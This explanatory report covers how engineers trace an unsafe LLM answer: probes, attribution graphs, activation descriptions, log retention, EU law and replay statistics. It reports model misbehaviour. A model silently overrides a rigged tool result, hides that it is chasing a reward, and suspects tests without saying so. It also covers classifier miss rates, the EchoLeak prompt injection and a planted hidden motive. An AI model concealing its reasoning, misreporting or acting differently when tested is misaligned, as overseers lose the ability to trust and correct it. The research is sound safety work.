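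Davies and Bearman say that Astra can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. They add that Google DeepMind calls Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though Argon's reasoning is still legible, and that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. Outside investigators often have less information than these companies. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) gave its monitor full reasoning from open models but only summaries from three Claude models, because Anthropic's interface returned nothing more.

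### What a probe's score means

A probe doesn't depend on what the model writes. To train one, researchers collect texts with known labels, such as requests for help with a cyberattack and ordinary coding questions. They run the texts through the model and save the hidden state at one layer for each token. Then they adjust the probe's weights until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. The simplest kind, a *linear probe*, has one weight for each number in the hidden state:

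p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For example, if the hidden state has only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the weights are (0.8, 0.3, −0.4), the weighted sum is 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 1.1. If b is −0.5, adding it gives 0.6, which σ turns into a score of 0.65. To score a whole prompt, the probe can average the weighted sums over all the prompt's tokens before adding b.

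The operator also has to choose a threshold. For the probes that detect requests for cyberattacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted total of errors. A false alarm on an ordinary prompt counted ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are rare and they didn't want to disturb ordinary users. They then tested the probes on new kinds of prompt, and also asked Gemini itself to read each prompt and classify it:

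| Error | Averaging probe | Sliding-window probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed attacks in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
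| Missed attacks disguised as a story | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because the harmless text outweighed the attack. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, and the 100 tokens of the attack each score 5 while the rest score −1. The average is −0.9993, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The sliding-window probe takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens, so it would still return 5. Although neither probe was trained on long prompts, the sliding-window probe handled them. But it missed over two-fifths of the disguised attacks.

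When attacks are rare, even a probe with a low false-alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a million prompts contain 100. The sliding-window probe would catch about 91 of them and wrongly flag about 7,000 other prompts, so only about 1.3% of its flags would be correct. Developers therefore often use a probe to decide which prompts need a closer look. When Kramár and colleagues sent the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either method alone, although the error bars were wide.

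Anthropic's classifiers work in a similar way. A first probe flags exchanges, and a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model, checks them. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average the score over a sliding window of tokens so that one odd token can't cause a whole conversation to be flagged. This system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, down from 0.38% for the previous generation. Because this counts all flags, at most 0.05% of traffic was wrongly flagged. The figure doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

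The *propositional probes* that Sisodia describes could be more relevant to a wrong answer about Australia. They extract simple facts from the internal state, such as that Greg works as a nurse. In tests with malicious instructions, hidden triggers and gender bias, the probes recovered the facts more faithfully than the model's own output did. If such a probe found "Canberra is the capital" inside a model that wrote "Sydney", the engineer would know that the model probably had the right fact available. But these probes extract facts stated in the model's input, and facts learned in training may be harder to extract.

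A high probe score means only that the model's internal state resembles those produced by the probe's training examples with the same label. It doesn't show that the labeled property caused the output. A probe for "this text is about Sydney" would probably score high just before the model writes "Sydney", but it might score just as high before "not Sydney but Canberra".

### Changing an internal state

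To test whether a property affects the answer, researchers change the internal state and observe what happens. This is called an *intervention*. One common method adds a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the original state, d is a direction associated with some property, and α is the strength of the change. If subtracting a "largest city" direction cuts the probability of "Sydney" from 80% to 10%, the information in that direction probably contributed to the answer. But a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model, so the engineer should also make a change of the same size in a random direction. If that cuts the probability just as much, the first result is very little evidence that the model used information about largest cities.

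An intervention requires some idea of what to change. *Attribution graphs* help researchers find candidates. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the model's MLP blocks from 30 million *features*. Each is active on only a few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the graph connects the features that were active and estimates how much each contributed to the others and to the output. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) gives the weight of a connection as:

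Aₛ→ₜ = aₛ wₛ→ₜ

Here aₛ is how active the source feature is and wₛ→ₜ is its influence on the target for that prompt. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and an influence of 0.4 on a "say Austin" feature, it contributes 1.2. If a "Dallas" feature with an activation of 2 has a direct influence of 0.1, it contributes 0.2. (These numbers are invented.)

Lindsey and colleagues used the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". A weaker link ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model apparently used both routes.

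The researchers then tested this in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" ones but left the "say a capital" ones largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. This is good evidence that the model used the state as an intermediate step.

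An engineer could do the same with "Sydney". If the graph contained a path through features for large cities, she could suppress those features and see whether the model wrote "Canberra". She would need the model's weights and a replacement model trained for it, so only the provider could do this for a closed model.

She also might not learn anything from the graph. Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successful ones. The replacement model doesn't fully reproduce the original, and the graph represents the gaps as error nodes that nobody can interpret. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so if the model wrote "Sydney" because it drew on the wrong word in a long prompt, the graph could show that word's effect but not why the model attended to it.

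### The labour of reading a graph

A raw graph can contain hundreds of features. Working out what they represent and grouping those with similar roles can take a researcher one to two hours per graph, according to Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini do the grouping instead, which cost about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a larger one. It found the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions like the Dallas one. Strengthening that step usually raised the probability of the right answer, even on questions the model had got wrong.

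The researchers used Gemma-2-2B, a small model, and mostly simple questions. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. They also made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia, had another model choose the ten most promising, and found two of those interesting. Automated labelling takes little effort, but people still have to decide whether a graph explains anything. *ADAG* (2026) comes closer to a safety investigation by applying automatic descriptions to harmful medical advice from Llama 3.1 8B.

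*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that produces descriptions in ordinary language. The method trains two copies of a model together, one to turn a hidden state into a short text and the other to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. A description earns a higher reward when the rebuilt state is more accurate. In the trained versions, the rebuilt states accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

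The researchers used this to study why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it called the tool and relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this, with features for "ends with 91" already active while the model read the problem. Someone comparing the tool's log with the final answer would have seen the mismatch, but not that the model had already computed its own answer.

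The descriptions often include invented details, such as quotations that appear nowhere in the prompt, so the researchers look for themes that recur over several tokens and confirm them by other means. In another test, they changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse", converted the edit into a direction and added it to the hidden state. This changed the model's rhyme only about half the time.

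Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports on a test in which automated auditors had to find the hidden motive of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Without access to the training data that had implanted the motive, auditors succeeded 12% to 15% of the time when they had text descriptions of the model's hidden states, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't. The method generates hundreds of tokens for each hidden state. At 300 tokens each, describing one layer's hidden states for a 1,000-token answer would take 300,000 tokens.

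### Tracing an answer to training data

After finding the internal steps that led to "Sydney", the engineer may also want to know where the model learned them. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, searches the training data of the institute's open OLMo models for passages that match an answer word for word. It might find "Sydney is the capital of Australia" on a web page.

A match shows that the training data contained those words, but not that they caused the answer. The matching words might come from a sentence that rejects the claim, such as "Many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia." Thousands of other texts that mention Sydney more often than Canberra could have had a larger effect without matching the answer. Testing this directly would require retraining the model without the passage, which is far too expensive for a single complaint.

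Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to prompts written entirely in English. The language of the reply appeared in descriptions of the model's internal states well before the model began to reply. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the responses in the original language. They searched for such examples and found them. This is stronger evidence than a text match, because they predicted what the data would look like before they found it. Anthropic's summary says that this data caused the behaviour, but the paper claims only that finding it corroborated the hypothesis. The paper doesn't describe retraining the model without the faulty examples.

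### How far inputs and outputs go

Arguably, an engineer seldom needs any of this. Anthropic's accounts of its six faults in 2025 and 2026 don't mention interpreting activations. Engineers found the faults with user reports, tests, and comparisons of code and configuration. xAI traced Grok's statements about South Africa to a changed prompt. In the Gemini tests, a language model that read only the text did about as well overall as the best probes, although it cost far more to run.

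Even the hint experiments establish influence without internal data, by comparing answers with and without the hint. An engineer can do the same with any part of a prompt:

effect = P(Sydney | full prompt) − P(Sydney | prompt without the sentence)

Suppose she runs each version 100 times and gets "Sydney" 30 times with the sentence and 10 times without it. The difference of 20 percentage points is about 3.6 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. If she ran each version only ten times and got "Sydney" three times with the sentence and once without it, the difference would be about 1.2 times its standard error and could easily be chance. The larger test costs very little if the model is available and its settings are known.

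Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case that this method handles well. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line in the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the line, it always gave an odd number. Comparing the outputs was enough to identify the line as the cause. The researchers then edited the internal descriptions to say that even numbers earned a penalty, and the resulting change to the hidden state made odd answers much more common. This supported the more specific explanation that the model had represented which numbers would earn a reward and acted on it.

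The objection is therefore right about many causes that engineers can fix, but much weaker for others:

| Possible cause | Inputs, settings and repeated tests | What internal evidence could add |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the prompt | Remove it and compare the answers | How the model used the sentence |
| A changed setting or model version | Run the old and new versions | Usually little |
| The random draw | Estimate how often the answer occurs | Little |
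| A missing fact | Ask the question in several ways | Whether the right answer is present inside the model |
| A memorised link instead of reasoning | Try many similar questions | Which route the model used for this answer |
| Faulty training examples | Look for a pattern across prompts | An idea of what to search for in the data |
| Suspicion that a request is a test | Make the request more realistic | Signs of suspicion that the model doesn't write down |
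| A brief hardware error | A replay will probably look normal | The wrong value, but only if the server saved it at the time |

If a sentence in the prompt causes the wrong answer, removing it will usually solve the problem, and the engineer may not care how the model used it. She has more reason to care when she can't test every input. For example, a model could answer 50 questions about capitals correctly either by recalling memorised pairs or by working through the intermediate step, and she couldn't tell which from the answers alone. But the model is more likely to fail on the fifty-first question if it relies on memorised pairs.

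The most serious problem for the objection is that a replay is itself a test, and the model may suspect this. If the model behaves differently when a request looks artificial, the engineer trying to reproduce an unsafe answer may get a safe one every time. Anthropic reports that the internal descriptions showed signs of such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, although the model never expressed it. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

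The researchers can't check these figures directly, since nobody can observe what a model believes. As an indirect check, they made the test scenarios more realistic, and signs of suspicion then appeared less often in the descriptions.

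## Who may keep and read the records

The engineer needs the original conversation to replay the "Sydney" answer, test its prompt sentence by sentence, or recompute the model's internal states. If the chatbot runs on her company's own server, the company decides whether to keep the conversation. If the chatbot calls a hosted model, she may also need the provider's copy, which can include a system prompt and reasoning that her application never received. The provider may have deleted that copy by the time she asks, or its privacy rules may stop its own engineers from opening it.

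### How long providers keep conversations

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API requests for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs can include the prompt, the response and the output of automatic classifiers. Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its page *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, so a customer can't count on the text still being there after a week. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default retains conversation content only for its most capable models. The two pages are hard to reconcile, but neither commits Anthropic to keeping text from its other models for a minimum period.

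Google's rules differ by service. According to its *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs from the Gemini API for 55 days. Google Cloud, which sells models to businesses, normally logs a customer's prompts for abuse monitoring only if a classifier detects suspicious activity.

| Service | Ordinary conversations | Flagged content | Opting out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days | Longer if OpenAI reasonably needs it to prevent harm | Zero retention, with OpenAI's approval |
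| Anthropic API | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, classifier scores up to 7 | Zero retention, by agreement |
| Google Cloud | No logging for abuse monitoring | Prompts up to 90 days | On request, with Google's approval |

Under a *zero-retention* contract, the provider doesn't store prompts or responses after answering. If a zero-retention customer sets a request to store the response, OpenAI ignores the setting. Anthropic and OpenAI both make exceptions to zero retention. Anthropic can still keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, for manual review. It can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for a particular model, after giving notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent a severe risk.

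The most capable models have stricter rules. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its Covered Models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, including Claude Fable 5.2. The company requires this because some attacks show up only across many requests, such as when someone rewords a forbidden question hundreds of times until the model answers. Anthropic offers some business customers a temporary exemption.

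These exceptions exist to catch misuse and do little to help someone investigating a bad answer. If a user asks for help with a cyberattack and a classifier flags it, Anthropic may still have the text two years later. But if a model gives a user the wrong dose of a medicine, probably no classifier will flag the answer, and the text will be deleted within a month. Some investigations take longer than that. Anthropic published its postmortem of the 2025 faults 43 days after the first one began. Under a 30-day limit, it would by then have deleted the API conversations from the first 13 days, unless it had a separate reason to keep them.

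Under OpenAI's terms, the prompt cache can also hold one piece of internal state, encrypted keys and values, on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours, even for zero-retention customers. Nothing in the terms suggests that engineers can use this data to investigate an answer.

### Who can open a conversation

Even if the text still exists, few people can read it. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, by default no employee can read the conversations that the company keeps under its 30-day rule. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automatic flag, and a log that they can't alter records every access. At Google, authorised employees may assess flagged prompts.

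These controls made Anthropic's 2025 faults harder to find. Anthropic wrote in its postmortem that its privacy practices prevented engineers "from examining the problematic interactions needed to identify or reproduce bugs", especially when users hadn't reported those interactions as feedback. It promised better tools for investigating feedback without giving up privacy, and asked users to keep sending reports.

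When a user presses the thumbs-down button, engineers are allowed to examine the conversation, and Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years instead of deleting it within 30 days. But people report only the failures they notice, so a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia won't report a model for giving that answer.

Privacy is a good reason to restrict access to text and to token IDs, which anyone with the tokenizer can turn back into text. It is probably also a good reason to restrict access to stored activations, since researchers can already use them to produce rough descriptions of a conversation. Privacy is a much weaker reason not to record the version of the weights, the sampling settings, the batch size or the name of the server. A provider could keep these records for years without storing anything users wrote, and they would have helped with several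 of the faults described earlier.

### What EU law requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people's credit, to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. A general chatbot answering a question about a capital city isn't one of them. Article 19 requires the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, to keep those logs for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Each duty covers only the logs that the provider or deployer controls, and other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

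Suppose a software firm sells a hiring tool that calls a hosted model. The firm is the provider of the tool, and an employer that uses it is the deployer. Neither controls the model company's server logs, which the company may keep for 30 days or less. If the firm wants to still have the prompts and answers after six months, it has to save them itself.

Article 12 mostly gives purposes for the logs rather than a list of fields they must contain. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. The Act lists minimum contents only for certain systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result.

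None of this concerns a model's internals. The hiring tool could probably comply by logging only times, applicants, scores and staff decisions. If a sampling bug had lowered someone's score, the log would contain the wrong score and its time, but not necessarily the token IDs or settings an engineer would need to find the bug.

The high-risk duties also don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to the European Parliament, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. These are delays of 16 and 12 months. In 2025, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC had a draft standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. A finished standard could settle some of what Article 12 leaves open.

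Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk have had a separate duty to report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2026 amendment kept the duties already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes.

It is less clear what evidence such a report needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these models, which called for the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and an analysis of the root cause. They point out that the EU hadn't explained how to do that analysis or what information to use. Under the draft's wording, a company that had kept few records could comply with a report that contained very little.

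### The order to preserve ChatGPT's logs

A court can also override a company's promise to delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of what ChatGPT had written for users. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats that users had erased (*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*). OpenAI said zero-retention customers were unaffected because it had never had their data.

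The newspaper had a reasonable argument for keeping the logs. ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run and its models change, so nobody could establish what it had told a particular user by asking it the same question later. But nearly all of the preserved conversations had nothing to do with the newspaper, and people who had deleted their conversations had good reason to think the records were gone.

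OpenAI's general duty to preserve new chats ended in late September 2025, but it had to keep the chats it had already set aside. In November, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that order in January 2026. Removing names and addresses helps, but a long conversation about someone's illness or job can still reveal who they are.

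### Leaving the records with the customer

The two companies have since designed systems that monitor for misuse without giving their staff access to the text. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes one that can store conversations in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's software scans them for patterns and sends any alert to the customer, whose staff review it. The company planned to introduce it in phases from autumn 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of an alert, while the customer gets the full alert and can choose to share the content.

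*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* objects that the companies' software must still decrypt and read the text to scan it, wherever it is stored. When the article appeared, neither company had published an independent audit of its design or addressed whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders couldn't check OpenAI's claim until the company published the technical details. OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper.

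These systems make an answer hard to trace mainly because they divide the evidence. The customer has the conversation, and the provider has the weights, the server's settings and any tools for examining internal states. Neither alone can recompute what happened inside the model. The provider can investigate a single complaint if the customer agrees to share the conversation. But a fault that affects a few requests at each of a thousand customers is hard to investigate, because no one has all the bad answers in one place.

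### Studying conversations in groups

Anthropic's Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, takes the opposite approach by combining many people's conversations and hiding the individual ones. *Clio* (2024) compares it to Google Trends, which reports what people search for without showing anyone's searches. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, describe its main steps:

1. A small language model writes a short description of each conversation and leaves out personal details.
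2. Another program groups similar descriptions and removes groups that are too small, for example those with fewer than 50 conversations.
3. A larger model reads a sample from each group and writes a title and a two-sentence summary.
4. A further model rates each summary from 1 to 5 for privacy, and a score of 3 or more is acceptable.

An analyst can also write a question for Claude to answer about every conversation, then see what share of conversations falls into each category. This could work well for some faults. When Anthropic's servers began inserting Thai characters into English answers, an analyst could have asked whether each reply contained a language the user hadn't used. A jump in yes answers on one date would have been a strong clue, and no person would have had to read a conversation.

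The method is much less useful for rare failures. In spring 2026, three outside research teams each used it on about 250,000 conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 contained a particular bad answer, a set that size would have 25 of them, and a minimum group size of 50 would remove them from the results. Even if the group were large enough, the engineer would get a percentage and a summary, with no prompt to replay.

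Anthropic also acknowledges that the categories depend on how the analyst words the question, and that errors are hard to catch because no one can read the underlying conversations. The outside researchers tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some worked there but produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, where casual and creative use is less common.

The privacy protection may also be weaker than it looks. Annamalai and colleagues tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats mixed into real ones from WildChat. An attacker who could add conversations to the data, and who knew a person's age, gender and one symptom, could extract the person's medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked less often as the number of conversations grew. Anthropic questioned how practical the attack was but acknowledged the risk and said it was considering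 several defences.

An audit by Imperial College London found no way to identify users in the data from the 2026 studies. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't consider an outsider who plants conversations to expose someone else's. Their experiment is a good reason not to treat the summaries as anonymous by design, though it doesn't show that anyone has attacked the live system this way.

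### Keeping records for an investigation

Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep detailed records of AI agents, which are systems that use tools to carry out tasks, and show the sensitive parts only to investigators. They divide the records into three categories:

| Category | Include in an incident report | Keep for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the parts that aren't sensitive | All inputs and outputs of the model and other components, including reasoning, with times and identifiers |
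| System | Exact model and system version, temperature, seed and public documentation | Training and design documents, and a log of changes for each version |
| Tools | Name, version, abilities and access requirements | What the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, its state before and after, and any errors |

In severe cases, the company might also let investigators run the same model version in the same environment, with access to its internals.

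Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for these records with EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public accounts don't establish whether the model mistook the hidden text for a request from the user or recognised it as suspicious and complied anyway. The first explanation might call for clearer marking of outside text, and the second for different training. To determine which is correct, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's reasoning, though Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning might be misleading.

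The list would cover most of what an engineer needs to find a changed prompt or a faulty tool. It leaves out the batch size at each step and doesn't specify token IDs, so it might not allow an exact replay, though both would be easy to add.

Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that companies extend when an incident needs more investigation. This is a sensible compromise, but it works only if the company learns of the incident before it deletes the records. With a 30-day default, the company could keep a conversation if the customer complained on day 20, but not on day 40. The company also has to decide whose records to keep. Keeping one customer's conversation is easy to justify, but finding out whether the same fault affected others might require keeping many people's conversations, which raises the same objection as the order against OpenAI.

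Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer retention from the start for riskier uses, such as financial advice or agents that can spend a user's money, which would help when people discover an incident late. But these are the conversations users would least want a company to keep, and some of the customers probably have zero-retention contracts.

The proposal also faces practical obstacles, many of which it lists. No secure system exists for sharing sensitive incident records between organisations, and regulators may lack the expertise to interpret them. If only a few people can see the evidence, the public has little way to check their conclusions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent". Companies are also unsure how the law would treat detailed incident records. A full account of a failure could become evidence against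 the company that kept it, so unless the law requires such records, some companies will probably keep less detailed ones.

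## Working back from one unsafe answer

In this invented example, a software company sells an assistant to pharmacies. When a pharmacist asks a question, the application searches a library of drug documents, adds the closest passages to the prompt and sends it to a hosted model. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* tested a similar real tool, which gave models drug monographs and dosing protocols to help pharmacists catch prescribing errors.

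A pharmacist asks a language model how much paracetamol to give a child who weighs 12 kilograms. At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the right answer is 180 mg, but the screen shows "Give 1800 mg". The pharmacist notices the error, asks the same question in a new conversation and gets "Give 180 mg". The company receives a photograph of the first screen, and an engineer has to find out what happened.

The correct second answer narrows the search. If the application always retrieved a document with a mistyped dose, for instance, the second answer would almost certainly have been wrong too. The engineer is therefore looking for something that differed between the two requests, or for a fault that occurs only some of the time.

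### Six possible causes

The application may have retrieved the wrong document. Its library includes a page on paracetamol overdoses, which lists 150 mg per kilogram, or 1,800 mg for this child, as an amount that can damage the liver. If the search scores this page and the ordinary dosing page almost equally, a small update to the index could change which one comes first. Another possibility is that a person made a mistake in a document that the application retrieves only occasionally. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit. Six described decimal errors, five of which led to ten times the intended infusion rate.

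The prompt or the chat template may have changed between the two requests, perhaps because the company was introducing a new system prompt to a few users at a time. The provider may have sent the requests to different versions of the model or to different pools of servers. Because of a fault in sampling, the server may have picked a token it should have excluded.

Everything may also have worked as designed. If the model gives the wrong dose a probability of one in 10,000 and it handles 20,000 such questions a month, the company should expect about two answers with that dose each month, even without a fault.

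Finally, the model may have answered correctly. If it wrote "180.0 mg" and the application removed the decimal point while formatting the text, the screen would show 1800 mg. The code that handles a model's answer can greatly change the result. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applied three rules for finding the final number to the same saved answers to 1,319 school mathematics problems, and the measured accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 90.4% depending on the rule.

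| Cause | Evidence that would identify it | In default records? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong retrieved document | The passages in the prompt | No, though the input token count may differ |
| Changed prompt or template | The final input token IDs, or dated copies of the prompt and template | No, though the input token count may differ |
| Different model or server pool | Identifiers of the weights and the replica | Partly: a model name and sometimes a fingerprint |
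| Sampling fault | Output token IDs, their log probabilities and the settings the server applied | No |
| Unlikely but normal sample | The same, with a trusted copy of the model for comparison | No |
| Display error | The model's output before the application formatted it | No |

The engineer should probably start with the two requests. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined failures reported by users of the open DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen models. In 239 cases the software ran but did the wrong thing, most often because of problems with the environment or configuration. A hosted provider handles much of that configuration, but the pharmacy company still controls the documents, the system prompt and the display.

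Even a default application trace includes token counts, which are a useful clue. Suppose the trace shows 2,000 input tokens for the first request and 1,964 for the second. The pharmacist typed the same words both times, so the application or the provider must have added different text. The engineer would learn much less from equal counts.

The output token count could help show whether the application displayed the answer correctly. If the tokenizer writes numbers one digit at a time, "180.0" takes five tokens and "1800" takes four. If the count were one higher than the displayed text requires, that would suggest the application had dropped a character.

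### What replays can establish

Suppose the counts match and nobody saved the prompts. The engineer can still ask the question again many times. If a fault affects a share p of requests, one replay misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent replays all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To find how many replays give a 95% chance, she sets P to 0.95 and solves for n:

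n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests to one model when it began in August 2025. With p = 0.008, the formula gives −2.9957 / −0.00803, or just under 373, so she needs 373 replays. In the error's worst hour, it affected 16% of those requests, and 18 replays would have been enough.

These numbers hold only if every affected request gets a visibly wrong answer. If the fault changes the dose in only one affected request in five, the share she can detect falls from 0.8% to 0.16%.

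| Share of requests that give the wrong dose | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.16% | 1,871 |
| 0.01%, the normal but unlikely sample | 29,956 |

The same formula shows that a few correct replays prove little. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains the rule of three, a shortcut that drug-safety researchers use when a side effect never appeared in a trial. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. After 100 correct replays, the engineer can therefore rule out only fault rates above about 3%. A fault with a rate of 0.8% would go unseen in 45% of such tests.

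The replays must also be independent. If the engineer sends all 373 in one session and sticky routing keeps them on one server, her chance of seeing the fault is 0.8%, the same as with a single replay. She should open a new session for each replay and check, if she can, that the provider routes each session independently.

Replays sent to a healthy server give no evidence about a fault on another server. On the healthy server p is zero, so the chance of seeing the fault is zero for any n, and the server would give the right dose a thousand times whether or not another server had the fault. Replays are equally uninformative if the provider has already fixed the fault, or if the fault appears only at certain batch sizes and the engineer runs her replays on an idle machine.

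If a replay produces 1,800 mg, she knows that the model and application can still make this mistake, but not why. She can then compare error rates between groups of servers. Suppose she sends 1,000 replays and the provider tells her which servers answered them. One pool of servers handled 100 of the replays and gave all four of the wrong doses. If the pool made no difference, the chance of all four coming from it would be about one in 10,000. Without the server names, she would know that four of the 1,000 replays gave wrong doses, but she couldn't link them to the pool.

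Reproducing an answer also doesn't prove what a particular user saw. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who had replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. His doctors didn't have a record of the conversation and could only infer from the dates that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. When they asked version 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with a remark that context matters but no specific health warning. They concluded that they would never know with certainty what he had read. Their test makes his account more plausible, but ChatGPT could have given him a warning that he ignored or forgot.

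### A record of 16 kilobytes

A small record made when the model answered would settle most of the pharmacy case without hundreds of replays. It would contain:

- the token IDs of the complete prompt and output, including any hidden reasoning
- the log probability of each output token
- the settings that the server applied, including the seed if there was one
- identifiers for the weights, the server build, the chat template and the replica.

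For a request with 2,000 prompt tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the token IDs take up 12,000 bytes at four bytes each. The 1,000 log probabilities add 4,000 bytes, for a total of 16 kilobytes. The settings and identifiers add perhaps a few hundred bytes. A million such requests a day would need about 16 gigabytes.

The identifiers are easy to leave out because they seem obvious at the time. *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) compared a new run of a coding test with an archived one. The archived temperature, top-p and length limit matched those of the new run. But the archive didn't include the tokenizer, chat template, stopping rules or identity of the weights, so the researchers couldn't rule out differences in those. They recommend storing a checksum of the weights.

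The build needs its own identifier because software alone can change a model's behaviour. Verma cites a survey in which researchers changed only the inference engine, keeping the weights, prompts, decoding, precision and hardware fixed. One reasoning model's accuracy on school mathematics varied by 16.6 percentage points across five engines. The success rate of attempts to get around a model's safety training changed by 8.9 points with identical weights.

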